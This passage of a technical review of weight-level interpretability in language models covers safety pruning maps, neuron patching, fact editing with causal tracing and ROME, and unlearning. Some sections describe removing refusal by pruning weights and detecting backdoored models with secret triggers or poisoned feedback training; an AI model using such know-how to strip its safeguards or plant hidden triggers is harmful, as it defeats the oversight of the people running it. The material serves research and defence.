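Here $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ each have perpendicular unit vectors as columns, which span subspaces of $k_1$ and $k_2$ dimensions, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Mode subspace overlap (MSO) is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if one contains the other. Random subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space have an MSO of $\max(k_1,k_2)/d$ on average, or about 0.1 for two 400-dimensional subspaces in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

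All the pairs of updates overlapped more than chance, but in the aligned models the harmful and mathematical updates overlapped most. If alignment and harmful training both acted on a dedicated safety subspace, we would expect their updates to overlap most, since they push safety in opposite directions. This comparison is confounded because the researchers made the harmful and mathematical updates with the same short training recipe, while the alignment update came from the developer's much longer training. The narrower safety tuning largely avoids this problem because it used the researchers' own recipe, and its safety update also overlapped most with the mathematical update.

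These tests are good evidence against using the main directions of a training update as a safety filter. They don't rule out that a small set of individual weights is specific to a behaviour, because each direction generally involves weights throughout a matrix.

### How can one pruned set reduce many kinds of harm?

Pruning the weights selected on malware requests also reduced hate speech, even though safety maps depend so much on their examples. Orgad and colleagues also compared the selected sets of weights layer by layer. The sets for two kinds of harmful answer overlapped more with each other than either did with the set for trivia questions.

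The results differ partly because the experiments concern different behaviours. Li and colleagues scored single weights on refusals, while Orgad and colleagues scored them on answers that comply with the request. Orgad and colleagues found that pruning weights could remove either refusal or the ability to write harmful answers while leaving the other intact, so a map of refusal can be unstable even if a map of harmful answers is stable. Why ten maps of refusal differ from one another remains unexplained.

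Different sets of weights might also have much the same effect. If a behaviour takes many steps, removing any one of several sets could make it fail, even if those sets have an IoU of zero with one another. The best evidence for this is the control in which pruning the next-ranked weights also reduced harmful output, although none of them were in the top-ranked set. Pruning them was clearly less effective in the hardest test, so the two sets are only partly interchangeable.

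Orgad and colleagues report that two methods for removing refusal from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had similar effects on behaviour, but the weights they pruned had an overlap of only 0.02%. How different the two sets are depends on how this overlap was measured, because one method pruned about 2,600 times as many weights as the other. Even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one, the intersection over union (IoU) would be only about 0.04%. If the 0.02% is an IoU, then about half of the smaller set lies inside the larger. If it is instead the share of the smaller set that also appears in the larger, the sets are almost completely different.

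Noise from cut-offs and small samples probably adds to the disagreement. A weight that ranks just inside the top 1% on one dataset and just outside it on another counts as a full disagreement, even though its score has barely changed. In Llama-2-7B, SNIP's joint IoU rose from 0.29 for the top 1% of weights to 0.42 for the top 9%, a far larger rise than chance overlap can explain.

Sample size may matter as well. When Orgad and colleagues chose the weights to protect for ordinary tasks, 412 examples worked better than the 128 that Li and colleagues used for SNIP and Wanda. Larger samples brought no meaningful improvement. None of these studies measured how the IoU changes with dataset size. Mapping refusal with 128, 512 and 2,048 examples from each of two sources would separate sampling noise from the effect of the source.

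The evidence is strongest that refusing and producing harmful text are different behaviours, and this difference explains most of the apparent conflict between the studies. There is some evidence that different sets of weights are partly interchangeable, while the size of the sampling noise is unknown. These explanations do not support the claim that a safety map shows *the* weights responsible for safety, because changing the data source altered the SafeNeuron map much more than drawing another sample from the same source did.

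An overlap score can't show whether two different maps are equally useful. Li and colleagues compared the selected sets without pruning them, and they present their results as a diagnosis of consistency, not a refutation of the methods' reported successes. To test usefulness, one could prune each of the ten sets and count refusals on the other nine datasets. If pruning each set reduced refusals on all nine, the low IoU would matter little to someone who only wanted to switch the behaviour off.

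It would matter more to someone trying to protect the behaviour. Freezing the weights in one map still lets fine-tuning change other weights the behaviour depends on. Published results on freezing are mixed. Li and colleagues cite two papers in which freezing the selected region kept a model safe during fine-tuning, and one in which it didn't.

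## Can a map lead from a failure to its cause and a repair?

A map that depends on its examples can still be useful for debugging, as long as the repair works on examples that the developer didn't use to make it. For the sharing mistake, the procedure would look like this:

1. Collect problems that the model gets wrong and similar ones that it gets right.
2. Score the weights on both sets.
3. Inspect the weights whose scores differ most.
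4. Change those weights.
5. Retest on new problems.

The passing examples matter as much as the failing ones. If they are Wikipedia articles, the difference will include every weight that helps with arithmetic. If they are near twins of the failing problems, such as "four siblings split \$20", most of those weights should cancel out. The quantity scored can also do some of the cancelling. Dividing by three gives \$6.67, so the developer could score the weights at the first digit of the answer on

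$$F = \log p(\text{6}) - \log p(\text{5})$$

A weight that makes both digits more likely by the same factor has no effect on $F$.

After step 3, the developer has a list of weights that may have contributed to the error. A high score means that deleting the weight should make the wrong digit less likely relative to the right one, which could happen for many reasons. The weight might help to count people, favour the last number mentioned in the story (three), or make the digit 6 more likely everywhere. To explain the error, the developer has to test one of these hypotheses. If the weight favours the last number mentioned, changing it should correct the answer to Greg's problem but make no difference to a version that lists the four people by name.

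Scoring is harder for models that write out their reasoning. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that scores based on the answer token saturate in every such model it examines. Presumably the model is almost certain of the next digit once it has written "20 ÷ 3 =", so the gradient there is close to zero. In Greg's case, it would be better to score the earlier point where the model writes that three people are sharing. Pruning by the answer-token score destroyed reasoning accuracy but barely changed perplexity, so a developer can't rely on perplexity in step 5.

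The same paper couldn't localise causal importance to groups of fewer than about 100 neurons, because the effects of single neurons cancelled out. It also couldn't separate importance for reasoning from importance in general. Both results suggest that the list of possible causes for a reasoning mistake will be long and will include many weights that the model needs for other things.

### Pruning the suspects

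Hatefi and colleagues carried out most of this procedure on OPT-125M, a small open model from Meta. They scored weights with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a neuron's relevance $R_j$ among its incoming weights in proportion to what each contributes to the neuron's sum $z_j$. Each score has the same form as weight times gradient, with $R_j/z_j$ in place of the gradient at the neuron.

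The division can produce very large scores. If a neuron adds two products, 2 and −1.99, the sum is 0.01, so the weights get 200 and −199 times the neuron's relevance. Hatefi and colleagues add a small constant to the denominator, typically a millionth, which prevents division by zero but hardly changes this example.

They averaged each component's relevance over 128 samples of general web text, and separately over samples of the unwanted behaviour. They then subtracted one average from the other and set to zero the components that were much more relevant to the unwanted behaviour.

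One of the behaviours was toxic text, tested on 93 prompts to which the model had given responses that scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on an automatic toxicity scale. Removing 100 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, from the first feed-forward matrices lowered the average toxicity considerably without worsening perplexity on Wikipedia text. The effect varied a good deal between prompts.

The other was repetition, which they measured by dividing the number of different tokens in a response by its length. They used 53 prompts for which this ratio was below a half. Removing about 7,000 weights, or 0.03% of those in the same matrices, made the responses less repetitive, again with little effect on perplexity. Removing 20 whole neurons also worked.

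These results are weaker evidence of a repair than they look, because Hatefi and colleagues show the effect on the same prompts they used to find the neurons and describe no separate test set. They also selected those prompts because the responses were extreme, so almost any change to the model that alters the responses will lower an average that starts above 0.9. Pruning by Wanda or gradient scores reduced toxicity less than pruning by LRP, so the choice of neurons seems to matter. Removing 100 random neurons from the same layers would show how much of the drop comes from selecting the prompts.

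The failing examples may also have been too few for this kind of score. In TinyLlama, another small model, LRP was unstable with few samples and kept improving as the number rose to 8,192. A developer investigating a new failure will rarely have that many.

The repetition prompts show how the choice of examples can make the cause of a failure harder to identify. The model responded to "Love is something that" by repeating the same sentence over and over, but the prompts also include "Repeat this forever:" and "Stop, stop, stop", for which repetition is a reasonable response. The map therefore mixes weights that get the model stuck in a loop with weights that let it continue a pattern or follow an instruction. Hatefi and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs samples that isolate the behaviour.

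Part of the cause also lies outside the weights. The researchers generated the repetitive responses by always choosing the most probable token, which they note encourages repetition. A developer could try sampling from the token probabilities before changing any weights. Pruning reduced the symptom, but the map didn't show why the model repeats itself or writes toxic text.

### Patching neurons in code models

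Deleting a weight can only remove its contribution, but fixing many failures requires the model to produce a different output. *Neuron Patching* (Gu, Aleti and colleagues, 2023) presents MINT, a method that changes a neuron's outgoing weights to make a code-writing model produce the right token. MINT applies whenever the model's most probable next token is wrong, and the developer has to supply the correct one.

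MINT first scores the feed-forward neurons by activation and gradient for the wrong token and keeps the top ten as candidates. It then computes a patch $s$, a direction in the residual stream that leads from the wrong token towards the right one, and blends it into the neuron's outgoing weights $r$:

$$r' = \frac{r + \alpha s}{1 + \alpha}$$

$\alpha$ is the smallest value that maximises the probability of the right token. Finally, the method tries the patch on each candidate and keeps the one that most narrows the gap between the two tokens. If five patches aren't enough, it restores the original weights.

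The last step is there because a neuron that contributes to a failure isn't always a good place to fix it. Gu and colleagues say they patch the neurons that solve the failure, not the ones that cause it. The patch works by adding some of the direction $s$ to the stream whenever the neuron is active, so it doesn't depend on why the model chose the wrong token.

On CoNaLa, a set of short Python tasks, MINT raised the share of correct tokens from 81.0% to 93.5% in StarCoder2-3B, usually by patching only one neuron per failure. A method that doubles the activations of "knowledge neurons" reached 82.8%. But Gu and colleagues measured this on the same tasks whose correct answers they had used to make the patches, so the result shows that the patches worked on those tasks but doesn't show that the model had learned anything about Python.

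They tested for that separately, with 450 short samples. After a repair that replaced one token with another, such as `return` with `yield`, they checked nine related samples that called for the same replacement and 14 unrelated ones. They also ran a version of MINT that chose its ten candidates at random. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, which should be large for related samples and small for unrelated ones.

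| Model | Related, MINT | Related, random | Unrelated, MINT | Unrelated, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-2B | 67.5 | 0.8 | 15.6 | 0.1 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 47.6 | 0.1 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 27.3 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 0.1 |

The random version consistently fixed the target failure, but the fix rarely carried over to related samples. Correcting a single case is therefore no evidence that a method has found the right neurons. The scores help fixes generalise, although activation alone did better on related samples in two of the three models. Adding the gradient mainly reduced side effects.

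The test has a serious gap because none of the unrelated samples have the same original token as the repaired one. A patch that suppressed `return` everywhere would do well on the related samples and might not harm the others, but it would ruin the model for ordinary programming. Testing the repair for Greg without a problem in which he gives all the money away would leave the same gap. The test also seems to use the same ten samples for three different replacements of each token. If so, most of these "failures" are arbitrary substitutions.

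One demonstration is closer to a realistic bug. A CodeGen model called a nonexistent function, `distance.manhattan()`, where the SciPy library uses `distance.cityblock()`. After the repair, the model used `cityblock()` when Gu and colleagues reworded the question and when they asked it to estimate the workload of a forklift. It still correctly used `chebyshev()` for another kind of distance.

### Is patching better than fine-tuning?

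The same four researchers later compared MINT with fine-tuning. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs*, also introduce STAR (semantic targeting for analytical repair), which patches many neurons at once. For every weight it computes a desired change $\delta$ from the difference between the wrong and right tokens, then takes steps of the form

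$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g)\,|\delta|$$

The gradient $g$ determines the direction of each step, $\delta$ determines its relative size, and $\eta$ is a fixed factor. The fine-tuning baseline takes up to ten ordinary gradient steps on the second feed-forward matrix.

The table gives the share of correct tokens on the repaired Python tasks, a score for generalisation to related samples, and a score for leaving behaviour on unrelated samples unchanged (specificity). Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

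| Model (before repair) | Method | Correct tokens | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B (76.6%) | MINT | 82.5% | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| | Fine-tuning | 90.9% | 0.988 | 0.039 |
| | STAR | 94.9% | 0.925 | 0.114 |
| StarCoder2-7B (80.8%) | MINT | 89.3% | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| | Fine-tuning | 95.1% | 0.959 | 0.336 |
| | STAR | 99.3% | 0.929 | 0.683 |
| OpenCoder-8B (71.3%) | MINT | 79.8% | 0.001 | 1.000 |
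| | Fine-tuning | 99.7% | 0.904 | 0.525 |
| | STAR | 99.7% | 0.378 | 0.891 |

STAR clearly beats fine-tuning only on StarCoder2-7B. On OpenCoder-8B, the two tie on the repaired tasks, and fine-tuning balances generalisation and specificity better. On CodeLlama-7B, both disturb unrelated samples so much that neither would be an acceptable repair. Fine-tuning is also faster, averaging 0.36 seconds per failure, compared with 0.64 for STAR and 2.68 for MINT.

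MINT did much worse here than in its own paper, where CodeLlama-7B had a generalisation score of 0.300 on what appears to be the same measure and benchmark. The later experiments capped the total change to any weight at 0.1, which may have made MINT's patches too weak. MINT also repaired one failure at a time, while fine-tuning and the version of STAR in the table repaired failures in small batches. When STAR repaired one failure at a time on StarCoder2-7B, it got 89.4% of tokens right, about the same as MINT.

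The fine-tuning baseline isn't especially strong either. It used a single learning rate and didn't mix ordinary code in with the failures, though doing so is a common way to limit side effects. A developer who tuned the learning rate and the data mix might do considerably better.

More precise localisation didn't make the repairs better. When Gu and colleagues restricted STAR to a small number of neurons, specificity was at least 0.94 in every model, but generalisation fell below 0.02. The narrow version changed so little of the model that it mostly fixed the one case it was given.

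Successful repairs can interfere with each other. When asked for a command to submit a job to several computers, StarCoder2-7B made four errors, including a path that began with `script`. STAR corrected the file name to `job.sh`, but the model then wrote `job/to/job.sh` instead of `path/to/job.sh`. Fine-tuning corrected the whole command.

### What did fine-tuning change?

If a mistake appeared only after fine-tuning, the developer can also look for its cause in $\Delta W$, the current weights minus the base model's. It's worth giving the base model the sharing problems first. If it also leaves Greg out, the fine-tuning probably didn't introduce the mistake, and there is little point in looking for it in $\Delta W$.

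*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) takes the 20 strongest output directions of $\Delta W$ for the attention output and down-projection matrices in each layer. It records how closely activations align with each direction on ordinary conversations, then flags any later input whose alignment falls outside the recorded range. Unlike an importance map, this analysis doesn't require examples of the failure.

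False alarms become rarer as the record grows. Among $n$ similar inputs, the chance that the newest has the highest or lowest value in a given direction is $2/n$, so the false alarm rate across $t$ directions is at most about $2t/n$. For a model with 32 layers, which has 1,280 directions, this bound falls below 1% after about 256,000 inputs.

Zhong and Raghunathan mainly tested their method on models with backdoors, which had been trained to answer harmful requests if the prompt contained a secret trigger. In eight of nine setups, the method flagged at least 93% of responses to triggered prompts, with false positive rates below 1%. In the ninth it flagged 67%. They attribute the lower rate to trigger words such as "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in the ordinary conversations, and got a much better result with other triggers. On five models whose feedback training had been poisoned,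 the method caught 98.7% to 100% of triggered prompts, while BEAT, a detector that doesn't use the weights, caught between 0.3% and 32% at a 2% false positive rate.

Developers can therefore use the difference in weights to detect when someone uses the trigger, but not to identify the trigger in advance. Detection was less reliable for models trained to forget a topic, at 36% to 95% of responses to questions about that topic.

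Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, try to describe the change in words. They fine-tuned 4,760 copies of a model, each to bring up a particular topic, such as American basketball, only after a secret code. They used 4,660 of the copies to train a single LoRA adapter. When the adapter is added to one of these copies, the model should correctly answer the question "What topic were you trained on?", even without the code.

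On the 100 remaining copies, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic. If the judge gave each copy a whole-number score, at least 76 answers received full marks. Guessing the topic from each copy's replies to 20 ordinary questions scored only 1.38. The adapter scored 4.66 and 4.58 on copies with a new kind of trigger, an invisible character.

These recovery rates are high, but Goel and colleagues had planted the topics themselves and knew what kind of change to ask about. An adapter trained on hidden topics was practically useless for summarising news stories that a model had learned, and vice versa. The method would therefore be little help with an unfamiliar kind of failure. It also uses the whole weight difference and doesn't indicate which weights a developer should change.

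Zhong and Raghunathan came closer to finding something unknown when they examined three released chat models (OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). They ran a million conversations through each model and, for every direction, collected the ten most extreme conversations at each end. A language model then summarised what those conversations had in common.

In Qwen, 26 directions had summaries that mentioned emojis, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. Zhong and Raghunathan then tested the models on 50 prompts for which an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emojis in 50% of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. To their knowledge, nobody had documented this habit before. All three models also had directions for writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator, and OLMo's public training data contains a few examples of this task.

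The number of directions is only a rough guide to behaviour. OLMo used emojis about four times as often as Llama but had fewer emoji directions. The method also found no directions for politics in OLMo, although political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of its fine-tuning data. Zhong and Raghunathan reply that training data doesn't always change a model's behaviour. This is plausible, but then it is hard to tell whether the method missed a change or there was none to find.

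The emoji habit is a real discovery about a released model, and the behavioural check makes it credible. But it isn't a failure that anyone needed to explain, and Zhong and Raghunathan didn't trace it to particular training examples or try to remove it. A much harder test would be to start from a fault that users have reported in a deployed model, find its unknown cause and repair it. Neither this audit nor the pruning and patching experiments included such a test.

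## Is the place a map points to the best place to change the model?

MINT, the neuron-patching method, changes whichever neurons fix a failure, whether or not they caused it. Most work on editing facts instead uses *locate-then-edit*, which means finding the part of the model that a fact depends on and changing that part. The assumption is that if a model's knowledge that the Space Needle is in Seattle depends on layer 6, then layer 6 is the place to write that it is in Rome.

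A map measures how much the output depends on a part of the model as it is now. It isn't obvious that this predicts whether editing that part will work, since an edit works if some new setting of the part gives the new answer and leaves other answers alone.

### Finding a fact and rewriting it

The standard way to locate a fact is *causal tracing*, which compares three kinds of run. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the Space Needle:

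1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noised run, but at one token and one layer put back the activation saved in step 1. The later layers then compute as usual.

The tracing effect is the fraction of the lost probability that comes back:

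$$\text{effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

If restoring an activation raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5. Repeating step 3 for every token and layer produces a map. In practice, researchers restore the feed-forward outputs of several neighbouring layers at once to get larger effects, but this blurs the map. With a window of ten layers, the score for layer 5 covers layers 1 to 10, while the score for layer 1 covers only layers 1 to 5, so the peaks tend to cluster at layer 5.

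ROME, an editing method by Meng and colleagues, then rewrites the fact in the down projection of one chosen layer. It treats this matrix $W$ as a lookup table. The activation $k$ that enters the matrix at the last token of "Space Needle" is the key, and the output $Wk$ is the value. ROME first searches by gradient descent for a new value $v^*$ that would make the model answer "Rome". It then changes the matrix so that the old key returns the new value:

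$$W' = W + (v^* - Wk)\,\frac{c^\top}{c^\top k}$$

Multiplying both sides by $k$ gives $W'k = v^*$ for any vector $c$ with $c^\top k \neq 0$. ROME computes $c$ from statistics on the keys of many other subjects, to change their values as little as possible. The output for another key $k'$ still shifts by $(v^* - Wk)$ times $c^\top k' / c^\top k$, so the edited model may also place a landmark with a similar key in Rome.

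Tracing scores activations, while the edit changes weights. A large effect in layer 6 shows that the layer's output carries information about Seattle during this run, but earlier layers may have computed most of that information.

### Does tracing predict where an edit will work?

By default, ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, because tracing effects averaged over many facts are highest in the early layers. Edits at that layer work well. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a single fact also shows where to edit that fact. They traced each of 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, then tried to replace each one with a false one, editing at nine layers in turn.

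The main measure, the rewrite score, is the increase in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible increase. An edit that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.91 scores 0.9. At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was $-0.13$, and at most other layers it was close to zero. If locate-then-edit were right, facts should be easier to rewrite in layers where their tracing effects are large. ROME also changed many facts whose largest tracing effects were outside the early layers it normally edits.

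Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in edit success they could predict from the layer alone, the tracing effect alone, and both together. The paraphrase score tests the edit on other wordings of the prompt, and the neighbourhood score measures whether similar subjects keep their old answers.

| Predictor | Rewrite score | Paraphrase score | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|
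| Layer | 94.7% | 27.9% | 1.1% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Both | 94.8% | 30.3% | 1.5% |

The 94.7% makes the choice of layer seem to matter more than it does. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Nearly all the variation must therefore be between the last layer and the rest, which leaves little for tracing to explain. This is less of a problem in the other two columns, where tracing still adds only 2.4 and 0.4 points. Side effects on similar subjects were almost unpredictable even from the layer.

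The result held for a second model, a second dataset and a second method of locating facts, which sets activations to zero. It also held for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so it isn't only because most facts are spread across the whole model.

Tracing was also little help in choosing which layer to edit when the editing task was more like tracing itself than replacing a fact is. Hase and colleagues tried erasing the true answer, strengthening it, and replacing it with whatever the model had said on the noised input. They also tried "fact forcing", which trains the model to give the true answer even when the subject is noised. Across several editing methods, tracing results explained at most 3.2 more percentage points of the variation in how well fact forcing worked than the choice of layer did alone, and at most 1.5 more in the other tasks. Fact forcing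 has little practical use, and even for that task it was better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

### Why dependence and editability come apart

The two-weight model from earlier shows how this can happen. It computes $y = 0.1a + 4b$ with $a = 5$ and $b = 0.5$, so its output is 2.5, of which $b$ contributes 2.0. A developer who wants an output of 3 could raise either $b$ to 0.625 or $a$ to 10.

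The developer also has a second input, 0 and 4, for which the output is 2 and should stay 2. The change to $b$ raises that output to 2.5, while the change to $a$ doesn't affect it. Although the output depends four times as much on $b$, $a$ is the better weight to edit because its input is nonzero only in the case the developer wants to change. Neither ablation nor tracing measures this.

An edit to one layer of a transformer can override a fact stored in another because each layer adds its output to the same residual stream. Suppose layer 5 adds 4 to the model's preference for "Seattle" over "Rome" and layer 12 adds nothing. An edit that makes layer 12 subtract 6 whenever the subject is the Space Needle changes the answer without changing layer 5, where the fact is stored. Hase and colleagues propose that edits override stored information in this way: "Many layers could store a fact, and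 it happens that some do." They add that this would be somewhat surprising, since swapping the layers of a transformer badly damages it.

On this account, a layer is editable if its input identifies the subject and later layers can still use its output. The second condition may explain why ROME does badly at the last layer. The edit changes the layer's output at the last token of "Space Needle", but the model makes its prediction at the end of the prompt. Only attention can carry the change between these tokens, and no attention follows the last layer's feed-forward part. The edit therefore can't affect the prediction, wherever the model originally stored the fact.

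### Choosing a layer by its gradients

Even if tracing a single fact doesn't help, a developer might want to know which layer is best to edit on average. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) tested this by editing facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B with R-ROME, a more stable version of ROME. The paper compared the best single layer for a whole dataset with the best layer for each fact.

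Using one layer for everything lowered rewrite accuracy only slightly. The loss was at most 2.4 percentage points on three of the datasets (ZSRE, CounterFact and WikiRecent), and the largest loss was 7.6 points, on WikiBio with Gemma3-12B. A map of individual facts, however accurate, can therefore improve only slightly on a well-chosen fixed layer.

Datta and colleagues call these fixed layers "golden", which suggests that they are rarer than the results show. For Gemma3-12B on CounterFact, the golden layer was 8 on a tenth of the data and 35 on the other nine tenths. On the larger part, editing layer 8 gave 99.4% accuracy and editing layer 35 gave 100%. This suggests that a range of layers work almost equally well, rather than one being special, and it fits the idea that many layers could hold a fact.

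The best layer to edit also depends on what the developer cares about. For Gemma3-12B on ZSRE, layer 18 was best for the edited question, layer 40 for paraphrases, layer 22 for questions that require a step of reasoning from the new fact, and layer 11 for leaving unrelated answers unchanged. In GPT-2 XL, the last layer was best at leaving unrelated answers unchanged on all five datasets, probably because editing it has very little effect on any answer.

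Testing every layer takes a lot of computation, so Datta and colleagues propose a score for choosing one, Layer Gradient Analysis (LGA):

$$\phi_L = \sum_i g_{L,i}^\top\, g'_{L,i}$$

For fact $i$, $g_{L,i}$ is the gradient of the loss on the old answer with respect to the weights of layer $L$, and $g'_{L,i}$ is the corresponding gradient for the new answer. The score is high for layers where both gradients are large and point in similar directions. Computing the score took about a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the time of a full search.

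In GPT-2 XL, editing the layers chosen by LGA gave overall scores 1.9% higher than editing those chosen by tracing, on average over datasets and editing methods. Datta and colleagues also compared LGA with random layers, a control that many editing papers leave out. On ZSRE, LGA's overall score was 8.7% higher than that of random layers, on average across the three models. Rewrite accuracy was 85% with random layers and 99% with LGA's in GPT-2 XL, and 82% and 95% in Gemma3-12B, but the difference was small in LLaMA2-7B, at 95.8% and 96.3%. Random layers did slightly better at preserving unrelated answers in GPT-2 XL and Gemma3-12B.

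The random figure is an average over only three layers, so one bad draw, such as the last layer, could account for much of the gap. Choosing at random among the middle layers would be a stricter control. Datta and colleagues also report that tracing did better than random choice. This doesn't conflict with the earlier experiments on GPT-J, because an average over many facts can point to a good layer even if each fact's map gives no useful information about that fact.

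The theoretical case for LGA is weaker than its results. Datta and colleagues prove, to first order, that a high score guarantees that a small change to the layer is enough to teach it the new answer. They argue that smaller changes preserve more of the model's other knowledge. In the two-weight model, however, raising $b$ by 0.125 breaks the second input, while the much larger change of raising $a$ by 5 does not. The size of the smallest sufficient change also depends only on the gradient for the *new* answer, but LGA did worse when it used this gradient alone, so something other than small updates must explain why the full score works.

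### Does WAG choose better layers?

In the later work, Datta and colleagues use the Weight-Adjusted Gradient (WAG) to choose which layer to edit. They rank all feed-forward weights by $|\mathrm{WAG}|$ and edit the layer with the highest average rank. Across LLaMA3.2-3B, Gemma3-12B and four datasets, the overall score was 3.38% higher than with layers chosen by tracing.

All of that gain comes from Gemma3-12B, where the score rose from 0.751 to 0.810 on ZSRE and from 0.576 to 0.621 on WikiCounterFact. On LLaMA3.2-3B, the score changed by less than 0.003 on three datasets and fell from 0.814 to 0.803 on WikiBio, so WAG did slightly worse than tracing on average. WAG also made the edit itself less reliable in one case, LLaMA3.2-3B on WikiCounterFact, where the model gave the new answer 95.5% of the time with WAG's layer and 99.5% with the layer chosen by tracing.

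Datta and colleagues report no error bars. The Gemma gains on ZSRE and WikiCounterFact are probably too large to be sampling noise, since each dataset has about 1,000 test questions. But they compared only two layers in each setting, and didn't test random layers or LGA, their own earlier method. The two papers share a model, a dataset and an editing method, so their results can be roughly compared. For Gemma3-12B on ZSRE, the overall score was 0.709 for random layers and 0.782 for LGA in the first paper, and 0.751 for tracing and 0.810 for WAG in the second. If the scores are on the same scale, WAG beat the other three in this one setting.

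Even if WAG clearly outperformed tracing, that wouldn't support locate-then-edit, because Datta and colleagues compute WAG from the loss on the new answer. For the Space Needle, the map would show which weights the probability of "Rome" is sensitive to, but not where the model stores "Seattle". LGA uses both answers. So both scores that do better than tracing depend on the change the developer wants to make, while tracing uses only the answer the model already gives.

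### Removing knowledge

Finding the old information should matter more when the aim is to remove it. Datta and colleagues tested WAG on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget some of the invented facts it has learned. Their baseline, GradDiff, updates every layer. They instead updated only the 75% of layers that WAG ranked highest and froze the rest.

The table shows means and standard errors over three runs. Utility measures how well the model retains the knowledge it should keep. The truth ratio is close to 1 when the model assigns wrong answers about the same probability as the right one. The last column is the statistical distance between the model's truth ratios before and after unlearning. Higher is better in every column, though the distance could also grow if unlearning merely damaged the model.

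| Model | Layers updated | Utility | Truth ratio | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3.2-3B | All | 0.565 ± 0.014 | 0.497 ± 0.056 | 0.588 ± 0.014 |
| | Lowest WAG | 0.578 ± 0.008 | 0.546 ± 0.043 | 0.607 ± 0.015 |
| | Highest WAG | 0.575 ± 0.006 | 0.541 ± 0.023 | 0.599 ± 0.013 |
| | Largest absolute WAG | 0.562 ± 0.002 | 0.589 ± 0.006 | 0.613 ± 0.007 |
| Gemma3-12B | All | 0.532 ± 0.039 | 0.289 ± 0.031 | 0.449 ± 0.012 |
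| | Lowest WAG | 0.549 ± 0.010 | 0.311 ± 0.014 | 0.468 ± 0.139 |
| | Highest WAG | 0.567 ± 0.040 | 0.340 ± 0.004 | 0.513 ± 0.004 |
| | Largest absolute WAG | 0.589 ± 0.042 | 0.360 ± 0.008 | 0.490 ± 0.007 |

On LLaMA3.2-3B, no gain reached twice its combined standard error. On Gemma3-12B, ranking by absolute WAG improved both measures of forgetting by more than twice the combined standard error, but it improved utility by only about one combined standard error.

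Datta and colleagues didn't freeze a random quarter of the layers for comparison, but two of their own rankings can nearly serve as that control. They score each layer by the average rank of its weights, so ranking the weights from lowest to highest instead of highest to lowest reverses the order of the layers. The "lowest" and "highest" versions therefore freeze quarters from opposite ends of the same ranking. On LLaMA3.2-3B, the two gave almost the same results. If the experiment followed the published formula, much of the benefit there may come from freezing some of the layers, and the choice of layers may matter little. On Gemma3-12B, the "highest" version did better on all three measures, so the choice may matter more in that model.

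Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, give a better reason to think that location matters. They agree that causal tracing is a poor guide, and found that fine-tuning the parts it selects was often no better than fine-tuning the whole model. But they attribute this to the way tracing selects parts by their effect on the output, which tends to favour the late steps that extract and format an answer. Changing those steps may leave the knowledge itself intact earlier in the model.

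Suppose a model's early feed-forward layers look up an athlete's sport, basketball, and add it to the residual stream at the athlete's name. Later parts then copy it to the end of the sentence. Changing only the later parts may be enough to make the model complete "plays the sport of" with "golf", but the model could still use the unchanged lookup to answer "basketball" on a multiple-choice question.

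To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from each layer's activations, and selected the layers where the classifiers' accuracy rose steeply. For more varied facts, they first identified the parts of the model that write the answer directly to the output, then looked for the feed-forward layers that supply input to those parts. They fine-tuned only the selected layers to give a new answer, adding loss terms to preserve other facts and general text.

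The edits were tested on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B with multiple-choice questions. Each edited model was also retrained on the original answers to half of the changed facts, to see whether the original answers to the other half would come back. Edits to the lookup layers held up better in both tests than edits to the parts selected by tracing, and they had fewer side effects. The controls included random parts of the same total size, random feed-forward layers and all feed-forward layers, so the advantage doesn't come simply from training fewer weights or from avoiding attention. The main results are averages over the three models, which could hide a failure in one of them.

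These results also limit what we can conclude from ROME's success at almost every layer of GPT-J. A high rewrite score shows that the model gives the new answer to a prompt, but the old fact may still be recoverable. Many layers may work equally well for a developer who only wants to correct a landmark's location, but someone trying to remove dangerous knowledge has more reason to find where the model looks it up. Guo and colleagues found where the model looks up facts by testing a hypothesis about the steps of the computation. This takes more work than ranking parts by importance, and it may not be possible for a behaviour that nobody understands.

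### Training the most important weights

Locate-then-edit has a counterpart in fine-tuning. If removing a super weight ruins a model, training a few such weights might be an efficient way to improve it. Subramanian and colleagues tried this on OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, training only the weights with the largest magnitudes on 2,251 questions from ARC-Easy. The table shows accuracy on the test questions, where guessing gives about 25%.

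| Weights trained | Number | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
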